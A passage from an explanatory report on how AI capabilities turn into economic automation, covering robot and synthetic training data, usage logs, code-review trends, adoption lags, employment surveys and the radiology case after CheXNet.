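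Robots have far less training data than language models. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) combined records from 21 institutions into just over a million examples of 22 types of robot performing tasks. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI announced its *GEN-0* models, which had trained on a much larger collection of 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, or about 31 years of continuous activity. A person reading day and night would need around 86,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. The comparison is rough because an hour of video and movement contains more detail than an hour of reading.

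Robot data were growing quickly, however. Generalist said it was adding 10,000 hours a week, enough to double its collection in about six months, which is similar to the recent doubling time of compute in leading AI systems. But at that rate, the next doubling would take a year and the one after that two years. To keep doubling its data every six months, the company would have to keep doubling the number of people and machines that collect it.

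The robots also improved predictably with more data. Generalist found that models with about one billion parameters stopped benefiting as the data grew, while models with seven billion or more kept improving. This resembles a compute threshold, but crossing it only lets a model keep learning from more data, so a large model without the data would gain nothing.

The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of robots handling objects for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Success in new places improved mainly with the number of different places and objects in training, and repeated demonstrations in the same place soon added little. Robots trained on varied data that four people could collect in an afternoon succeeded about 90 percent of the time at two simple tasks in new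 places.

That is encouraging for simple tasks that people can demonstrate quickly. It is weaker evidence about boiler repair, where each demonstration needs a broken boiler and a skilled engineer, and a mistake can be dangerous. Physical work also uses many motor skills that evolution has refined in people, so robots may need more practice than a human apprentice.

Other tasks depend on information that has to be collected from the physical world. No model can tell from a photograph whether a wall is damp behind the wallpaper. A cheap moisture sensor might let a simple program do it, which would lower the compute the task requires. Experiments also take time. A landlord who wants to know whether a new paint keeps mould away through the winter has to wait until the winter is over. Testing the paint in 100 flats would make the answer more precise but wouldn't provide it any sooner. Davidson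 acknowledges that the need for physical experiments could slow progress in computer hardware even after the arrival of AGI.

### Using compute to make data

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute produces data. A system that plays chess against itself needs no human games, because the rules determine who wins. In *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University generated 100 million geometry problems with proofs and trained a model on them. The resulting system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems. In both cases, a computer could create the examples and guarantee that they were correct.

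Training in simulation has also worked for physical skills, including walking, which Moravec placed among the hardest abilities for machines. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. The simulated robots learned to cross flat ground in under four minutes and rough ground in 20, and what they learned also worked on a real robot.

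Training robots to handle objects has been harder. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI gave a simulated hand the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The real hand then solved the cube 60 percent of the time from moderately difficult positions and 20 percent from the hardest. Contact between fingers and a moving object is difficult to simulate accurately, and wet cloth or a corroded pipe would be harder to simulate than a cube.

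An AI trained in a simulation can also learn the wrong thing if the simulation contains mistakes. In one of Moonshot's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulated human body and trained it to walk for 11.2 seconds. Maier reports that, in the process, the model corrected 36 errors in the calculation of how the shoulder muscles pull. AI may therefore be able to improve simulators as well as use them, if it has reliable measurements to compare them with.

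Synthetic text has a similar weakness. Shumailov and colleagues, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), found that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lost the rare cases in the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this happens when synthetic data replace real data, and that performance holds up when developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to them. Rare cases are often the ones that matter for unsupervised work, so developers still need real examples of them.

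Training on computer tasks already uses automatically generated tasks. *UI-Mate* creates tasks and graders together, because writing them by hand is expensive, and then tests the graders for faults. This could make practice on office software much cheaper, since a program can check a spreadsheet or customer record after each attempt.

An agency could likewise use AI to invent a million deposit disputes overnight. The facts might be realistic and the arguments well written, but AI would also have to invent the decisions. If those decisions were stricter about stained carpets than real ones, a model trained on them would learn to give up disputes it could have won. The agency could discover the mistake only by comparing the invented decisions with real ones, which it would have to wait for adjudicators to make.

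## Records of use: how people and AI divide tasks at work

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of what people ask for and what they get back. If the clerk at the letting agency uses a chatbot for rent reminders, the log shows whether the clerk asked for a letter and left, or worked on it through several drafts. Anthropic publishes statistics from such logs in its Economic Index, which samples conversations with its Claude models and matches them to tasks in the O\*NET database.

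### What counts as automation

In the index's March edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into five types and grouped these as automation or augmentation. The table gives an invented example of each:

| Type | What the clerk does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | asks for a reminder and takes the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | asks for a reminder, then for a firmer tone | Automation |
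| Task iteration | works on the wording with AI over several turns | Augmentation |
| Validation | writes the reminder and asks AI to check it | Augmentation |
| Learning | asks how much notice a tenant should get | Augmentation |

In the threshold models, nobody works on an automated task, but the index defines automation more loosely. It counts a directive conversation as automation even if the clerk then corrects the amount owed and asks a colleague to approve the letter. It also counts a feedback loop, even though a clerk who asks for a firmer tone has read and judged the draft. The automation share therefore probably overstates how often AI took over a task.

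### Chat and business use

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, 49 percent of conversations were automated and 47 percent were augmented in August 2025. Anthropic found that by November, augmentation had risen to 52 percent and automation had fallen to 45 percent. Augmentation reached 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Chat use had not shifted towards automation, even though Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, a much better programming model, three months earlier.

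Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude through an interface called an API. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai. The API work included answering billing questions. Between November and February, the shares for sales outreach and for monitoring financial markets at least doubled.

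Part of this gap arises because firms are most likely to connect their software to AI for tasks they already want done without anyone typing requests. People may also be involved in ways the API log doesn't record. If the clerk approves each reminder in the agency's own program, the log contains only the request and the draft.

Automation in API traffic then fell sharply in February, which PPC Land attributes to a shift in how the index classifies workflows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had grown to a large share of the traffic, and it splits a job into small requests that the index labels as distinct tasks. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that businesses took work back from AI.

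The automated share of all use can also change while the shares within chat and the API stay the same. Suppose 50 percent of chat use and 77 percent of API use is automated, and a fifth of all use goes through the API. Automation then makes up 55 percent of the total. If the API grows to half of all use, automation rises to 64 percent. Programming has been moving from chat to the API in this way, so the flat trend on Claude.ai is weak evidence about automation as a whole.

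In June, Anthropic (2026) compared the same kinds of output across products and rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

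More capable models explain only part of this. When Anthropic compared conversations that all used its Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. AI with about the same training compute can therefore share a task with a person in one product and do nearly all of it in another. People who want to hand over work may choose Claude Code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the product's effect. A compute threshold can't represent either the product's effect or users' choice of product.

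People also stayed more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. These shared tasks would therefore carry more weight in Davidson's pay-weighted forecast than in a simple count of tasks.

### What logs leave out

A log of AI use doesn't include the reminders that clerks write without AI. The 77 percent figure is a share of business requests to Claude, so it doesn't measure the share of business work that AI does. Anthropic also reports that, for about 49 percent of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks have appeared in its samples. A task can appear there even if most people who do it have never used AI for it.

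Logs also end too early to show what people do with the AI's output. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the researchers could see whether a programming session produced code that passed tests, but not whether anyone later used the code. Similarly, the logs could be identical whether a clerk discards an AI-written report or sends it unread.

The users also differ from the wider workforce. Anthropic linked a survey to the logs of about 9,700 people, of whom about 30 percent had computer or mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of US workers. They said AI could do more of their work than the logs showed for their occupations, perhaps because people who answer such surveys use AI more than their colleagues do. Anthropic also has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, as Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution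 than apocalypse* (2026) points out.

### Who decides what in programming

Software development is the most advanced case, and it leaves better records than most work. Programmers save each change, and their systems often record who reviewed it and whether someone later reversed it.

Anthropic's study of programming covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

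On average, Claude made nearly a third of the planning decisions and people made a fifth of the execution decisions. A threshold model that treated planning and execution as separate tasks, with only execution automated, would therefore not fully match these records. The balance also varied between sessions. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when people made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

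How much the AI did also depended on the user. An instruction from someone the classifier rated a novice at the task typically led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or better. The comparison adjusted for the kind and estimated value of the work, but not for which model people used.

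### What happened to review when output doubled

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

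AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and attributed about a 1.5-fold rise to AI. The rest came from a company-wide increase that AI may or may not have caused. They also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40 percent more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest AI use.

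The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. For every 100 changes in early 2025, these figures imply roughly the following:

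| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| With some human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers checked about 84 percent of changes by the end, up from 19 percent.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise. This could mean that the AI's code and reviews were good enough to need less human attention. But this measure only includes faults that someone notices soon and fixes by undoing the change. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that they can't rule out other defects or code that is harder to maintain.

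It is also unclear whether people became less involved because AI had become reliable. Each reviewer's workload had doubled, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Under the stopping rule for the letting agency's reports, it is also worth checking less when a reviewer's time becomes more valuable, even if AI makes as many mistakes as before.

Public projects show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The rate for "fleet operators" fell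 below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Like an average success rate, this figure doesn't show whether AI now handles some kinds of change, such as routine updates, entirely on its own or whether every kind sometimes needs a person's help.

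### How much of the gain reaches users

A developer can write several times as much code without releasing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

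The gains were smaller for finished software than for the code written. MIT Sloan puts the rise in releases at 30 percent. For interactive agents, IT Brew reports that lines of code rose by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because AI can write a long program where a short one would do. But even pull requests rose about three times as much as releases.

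Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and zero would mean that it can't at all. The exponents in the threshold models' formulas for output are equal to:

1 ÷ (1 − elasticity)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of about 1.33. Unlimited AI in half of all tasks would then multiply output by about 2.5, compared with 4 to 8 in the three models. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from one industry, while the models apply their elasticities across all tasks. Firms may also get better at substituting AI for people once they have had time to reorganise. People interviewed at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising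 roles and workplaces around AI.

Better AI might also remove some of the bottlenecks. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can take over the later stages of a process when they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. But it would not remove every limit. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use didn't. AI that tested and released software by itself would produce more apps without giving people more time to use them.

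Anthropic's staff have run into a limit on their attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

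If a session takes 100 minutes and the agent works for 20 of them, doubling the agent's speed shortens the session to 90 minutes. Even an instantaneous agent would only shorten it to 80 minutes. The effect on the company's output is harder to calculate, because an employee may be helping one agent while five other agents wait. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents and their work also rose from 10 to 22 percent.

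### Whether sharing is a stage on the way to automation

Of the tasks in these records, code writing at the company He and colleagues studied comes closest to crossing a threshold. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent in little more than a year, most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5. A forecaster who expected a better model to take over code writing would have been largely right.

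The developers' output, by contrast, rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and kept rising with accumulated use. Developers who used AI didn't gain significantly more than those who didn't after any of three major model releases. This is weak evidence that the releases had no effect, since only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last one and a better model could have helped everyone at once. The gain was about 44 percent in newer collections of code and 12 percent in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. The same kind of task can therefore pass to AI at different times within a single company.

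Some small tasks seem to have passed to AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team at Anthropic that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 the team started using AI for this and moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. But Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Fortune (2026) that no job in O\*NET had all its tasks handled by Claude.

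Other evidence suggests that people don't simply delegate more as they get used to AI. Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more with Claude than newer users did and gave it fewer one-off instructions. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after Anthropic controlled for task, model, country and type of use. But early users may differ from newer ones in other ways, and those who found Claude unhelpful had probably stopped using it.

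A steady split between automation and augmentation could also hide changes in which tasks people share with AI. Suppose the clerk shares ten tasks with AI this year. Next year she hands five of them over to it entirely but starts sharing five harder ones. The number of shared tasks in the log will be the same in both years. Something like this may be happening in programming. Anthropic estimated that the value of an average Claude Code session, judged by what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. Its own employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. To find out whether sharing is temporary, researchers would have to follow the same task at the same firms for several years and record the checking that people do outside the chat.

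## How long adoption takes after AI can do a task

A letting agency can keep writing its own reports for years after AI becomes able to write them. Davidson distinguishes the necessary deployment lag, which is the time an organisation would need to start using AI for a task if it made this a priority, from the actual lag, which is the time it takes in practice. His "readily" condition limits the necessary lag to a year but doesn't limit the actual lag.

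### What an agency waits for

Some of the delay comes from finding out whether AI works. An agency that writes 25 reports a month needs a year to collect the 300 error-free reports that would make it confident of an error rate below 1 percent. A national chain using the same AI to write 3,000 reports a month needs three days.

AI also needs access to the tenancy records and photographs. An agency that keeps them on paper has to scan them first, and one with old software may have to replace it. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that size and digital infrastructure predicted whether Danish firms adopted AI and related technologies.

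Redesigning the work can take longer. If AI drafts the report while the clerk is still in the flat, the agency might want some clerks to inspect flats all day and others to check drafts, which would change their rotas, pay and supervision. The clerks who check drafts would need practice at spotting errors in text they didn't write. If AI saves half of one clerk's time, the agency saves no wages until it finds the clerk other work or someone leaves.

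Employers themselves cite most of these reasons. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, first surveyed employers about AI in 2022, in finance and manufacturing. According to OECD slides, the barriers they named included cost (55 percent), lack of skills (42 percent), doubts about the benefits (32 percent) and regulation (22 percent). ChatGPT came out later that year, so these answers concern older kinds of AI. Skills still seem to matter, since the OECD reports that half of the small and medium-sized firms not using generative AI cite a lack of them.

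### Permission in stages

Regulators can also keep people involved after AI is able to do a task. In October 2026, a pilot in Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

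The AI could be identical at all three stages, but the state knows more about it at each one. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 percent. After 500 patients with no serious errors, that limit falls to 0.6 percent. A threshold model can't represent these stages because the compute doesn't change between them.

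Acne is common, so reaching 500 patients may not take long. The same schedule would take ten years for a disease with 50 new patients a year. The permission also covers only one company's product for one condition in one state, although Utah has already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

### How long earlier technologies took

The best-known measurement of an adoption lag is for electric power in factories. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to the history website HNN, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and took roughly another two decades to reach half.

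In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, a single large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the floors around the engine. Many first used electricity by replacing the engine with one big motor and changing nothing else, which gained them little. The larger gains came in the 1920s, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Until then, it was often unprofitable to scrap a building that was still usable.

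A factory could have swapped its engine for an electric motor within a year, but probably couldn't have built and equipped a new plant that quickly. Under Davidson's one-year condition, electricity could "readily" do the job in the old way long before it could do it in the new plants that made the switch profitable.

Other technologies also spread slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies arrived sooner. That lag covers only the time until a technology first reaches a country. A chatbot can reach most countries on the day of its release, but people there may still use it little. Comin and Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018)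 that differences in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while differences in intensity of use had widened.

Even firms that adopt a technology early may see little benefit at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose an agency has ten clerks who write reports. In the first year, two of them sort old records and rewrite procedures instead, while the other eight use AI and each produce 10 percent more. The agency's output falls by 12 percent. In the second year, all ten write reports, each producing 30 percent more than before AI, and output rises 48 percent from the first year. Official statistics count the two clerks' wages as a cost but mostly leave out the value of what they built, so they understate productivity in the first year and overstate the later growth.

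Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have raised measured US productivity by 15.9 percent in 2017. The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak early results, but an AI that was not very useful would produce the same results, and telling the two apart requires data from later years.

### How many firms use AI

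Estimates of AI adoption vary widely, partly because surveys ask different questions. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) uses the US Census Bureau's survey of hundreds of thousands of businesses, which found in September 2023 that 3.7 percent had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Denmark's official survey of firms' technology use.

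The table also includes OECD averages from Kommersant's *Эксперты ОЭСР выявили зависимость внедрения ИИ от размера предприятий* (2026) and two European Central Bank (ECB) surveys, reported by Cyprus Mail (2026) and in Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

| Reported by | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabarrok | Late 2025 | US firm used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | about 10 percent |
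| Tabarrok | From November 2025 | US firm used AI in any business function | about 18 percent |
| Kommersant | 2025 | Firm in an OECD country uses AI | 20 percent (large firms, over 52) |
| Bonin and colleagues | 2025 | Danish firm uses AI | 43 percent |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Executive says the firm uses AI | 69 percent |
| Cyprus Mail | March 2026 | Euro area firm uses AI | 60 percent of the smallest firms, almost 90 of the largest |
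| Business Quarter | November 2026 | Euro area worker uses AI at least weekly | 44 percent |

In the US, changing the survey question nearly doubled the estimated rate of AI adoption, even though no firm had changed its use of AI. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

None of these figures is the share of tasks that AI does. Suppose that 43 of 100 equally large agencies use AI for something, and 20 of them use it for half of their condition reports. AI then helps with 10 percent of all condition reports, and writes even fewer without a clerk's help. In the four-country survey, more than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but their average use was 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

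Firm surveys can also miss use that managers don't know about. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that in Denmark, about 40 percent of workers in occupations well suited to chatbots had used them at work even where employers didn't encourage it.

### Pay, hours and hiring

In the US Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI hadn't affected their total employment in the previous six months, and about as many reported an increase as a decrease. If AI were taking over many tasks soon after it could do them, employment should change at the firms that use it.

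The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) reports that 39 percent of employers using AI had added staff over the past year and 11 percent had cut staff. Among employers not using AI, 12 percent had cut staff. Of the employers using AI, 71 percent expected it to have no effect on their headcount in the coming year.

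Among firms that cut jobs because of AI, 38 percent only paused hiring, 28 percent only dismissed people and 31 percent did both. A hiring pause reduces staff slowly. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, a firm that replaces nobody needs more than three years to shrink by 30 percent, even if AI could do the work from the first day.

Managers have also expected AI to reduce staffing faster than it has. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction in 2026.

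Denmark allows a stricter test because researchers can link survey answers to monthly records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including office clerks, teachers and software developers. They compared people who adopted chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, adoption had not measurably changed earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at the same rates as other workplaces.

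The work itself had changed more than pay or hours. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. Eighty-five percent of users spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Models with shared tasks predict such changes, which data on pay and hours alone would not show.

Bonin and colleagues found a different result among firms that first reported using AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11 percent further below its earlier trend than employment at firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which hired less rather than dismissing more people. Employment fell 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent in others.

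Bonin and colleagues' data run a year longer, but that explains only part of the disagreement, since the gap was already about 6 percent after two years. They also studied all kinds of work and only the earliest adopters. They don't claim that AI caused the gap, because firms that adopted early may have been planning to hire less anyway. About half of the firms using AI said it hadn't yet been profitable, which would be surprising if it had already replaced a tenth of their staff. Still, the gap is concentrated in exposed occupations, as one would expect if AI had started to take over tasks. It began to open in 2023, the year of adoption, and widened steadily, as it would if firms handed work over gradually.

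### The case that adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly, however fast its abilities improve. They divide the process into stages, which Narayanan illustrates in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. Early adopters then use the product to make simple apps, and only later do people adapt to what it makes possible. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing their view with a much faster forecast, separates choosing to use a product from changing the processes, laws and norms around it, and gives the expected timescale as decades.

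Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and they expect this to hold even if AI learns to improve itself. If they are right, compute thresholds could describe what AI can do but still predict its economic effects poorly.

The historical examples in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* are weaker evidence of slow adoption than they might seem. It notes that electricity took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. But for much of that time Waymo's cars couldn't drive safely without a person, so the company mostly spent those years making the AI capable. Electricity also required new buildings, while a chatbot runs on computers that offices already own. The ECB's economists similarly say that firms can use AI without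 investing in it, according to Cyprus Mail.

People have taken up chatbots quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Revenue has also grown faster than forecasters expected. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

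User counts are weak evidence about the later stages, since someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as a user. Revenue is better evidence, because firms tend to stop paying for tools that don't help. But $100 billion is small on the scale of the threshold models. Davidson calculated that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to have automated 1 percent of cognitive tasks. Customers presumably get more value than they pay for, so AI may have passed 1 percent, but the revenue is far below what automating 20 percent would imply.

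Weather forecasting shows how short the lag can be. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, as AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. Conditions were unusually good for adoption because the centre's forecasters already compared many computer models, so adding another took little reorganisation. They could also see within days which model had been right about each storm.

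Yet people still issue the centre's forecasts. According to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts through early September, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead. AI quickly became useful to the centre, but better accuracy on part of the task wasn't enough for it to replace the forecasters.

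### Whether lags are short in AI research and chip production

Davidson expected adoption lags to matter less in AI research and chip production, where they would most affect his forecast. Neither deals directly with the public, so they face fewer regulations and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. If AI speeds up both, effective compute keeps growing quickly even while businesses such as letting agencies are slow to adopt it.

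For AI research, the first part of this looks right. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, and Anthropic's agents work more hours than its staff. The effect on progress is less certain. In October 2026, DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before also suggests an effect. The remaining delays come from inside the companies, where people still have to steer and review the work. Davidson's two reasons don't apply to these delays.

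Adoption time probably differs between chip design and chip manufacturing. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that the company had used AI to lay out parts of three successive generations of its AI chips. But manufacturers may have to upgrade their plants or build new ones before they can make a better design, so Davidson's simulation includes a delay between hardware research and the production of new chips.

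### Whether better AI shortens the wait

Davidson also argued that better AI could bring the actual lag closer to the necessary one. Danish firms' use of AI rose from 15 to 43 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the models improved greatly. But firms also had two more years to hear about AI and try it, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the rise came from better models.

Comparisons at a single point in time suggest that organisations strongly influence AI adoption. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, put Danish firms' use at double the European average, though firms across Europe could buy much the same models. Within Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that chatbot use ranged from 41 percent of workers where employers had no policy to 93 percent where employers combined encouragement, training and their own tools. Workplaces that were already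 keener on AI may have done more to support it, so the policies may not explain the whole difference.

Better AI should shorten some delays more than others. An agent that can read scanned tenancy files and operate old software removes much of the work of connecting AI to an agency's records. An AI that needs fewer instructions reduces the need for training. But neither improvement gives a small agency more reports to test the AI on. If the developer replaces the model every six months, an agency that writes 25 reports a month sees only 150 from each version. Even if it finds no serious errors in them, it can be confident only that the rate of serious errors is below 2 percent, unless it assumes that each version is at least as reliable as the last.

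## Radiology and translation after AI matched human performance

Radiologists and translators have worked alongside capable AI for longer than most professionals. Google Translate has been free to use since 2006, and in 2017 researchers reported that an AI system could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. US radiologists have since become better paid and harder to find. US translators now make up a smaller share of the workforce, and their pay has fallen below the average for all jobs.

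### Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts the speech.

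Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images, a subject on which he was an expert. But his advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and who may sign the reports. Anyone who relies on the threshold assumption makes a similar leap, from what AI can do to what employers will soon use it for.

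Hinton has since revised the forecast. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now thinks that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them. In an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said his timing was off by about a factor of three. That would move his five-year forecast from 2021 to about 2031, so it could still come true.

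### What CheXNet matched

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network on a public collection of about 100,000 chest X-rays. A program had taken the labels from radiologists' written reports. The researchers then tested the network on 420 other X-rays, which four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years' experience also labelled. They compared the readers' F1 scores for pneumonia:

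F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of a reader's pneumonia labels that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of pneumonia cases that the reader finds.

| Reader | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 |
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 |

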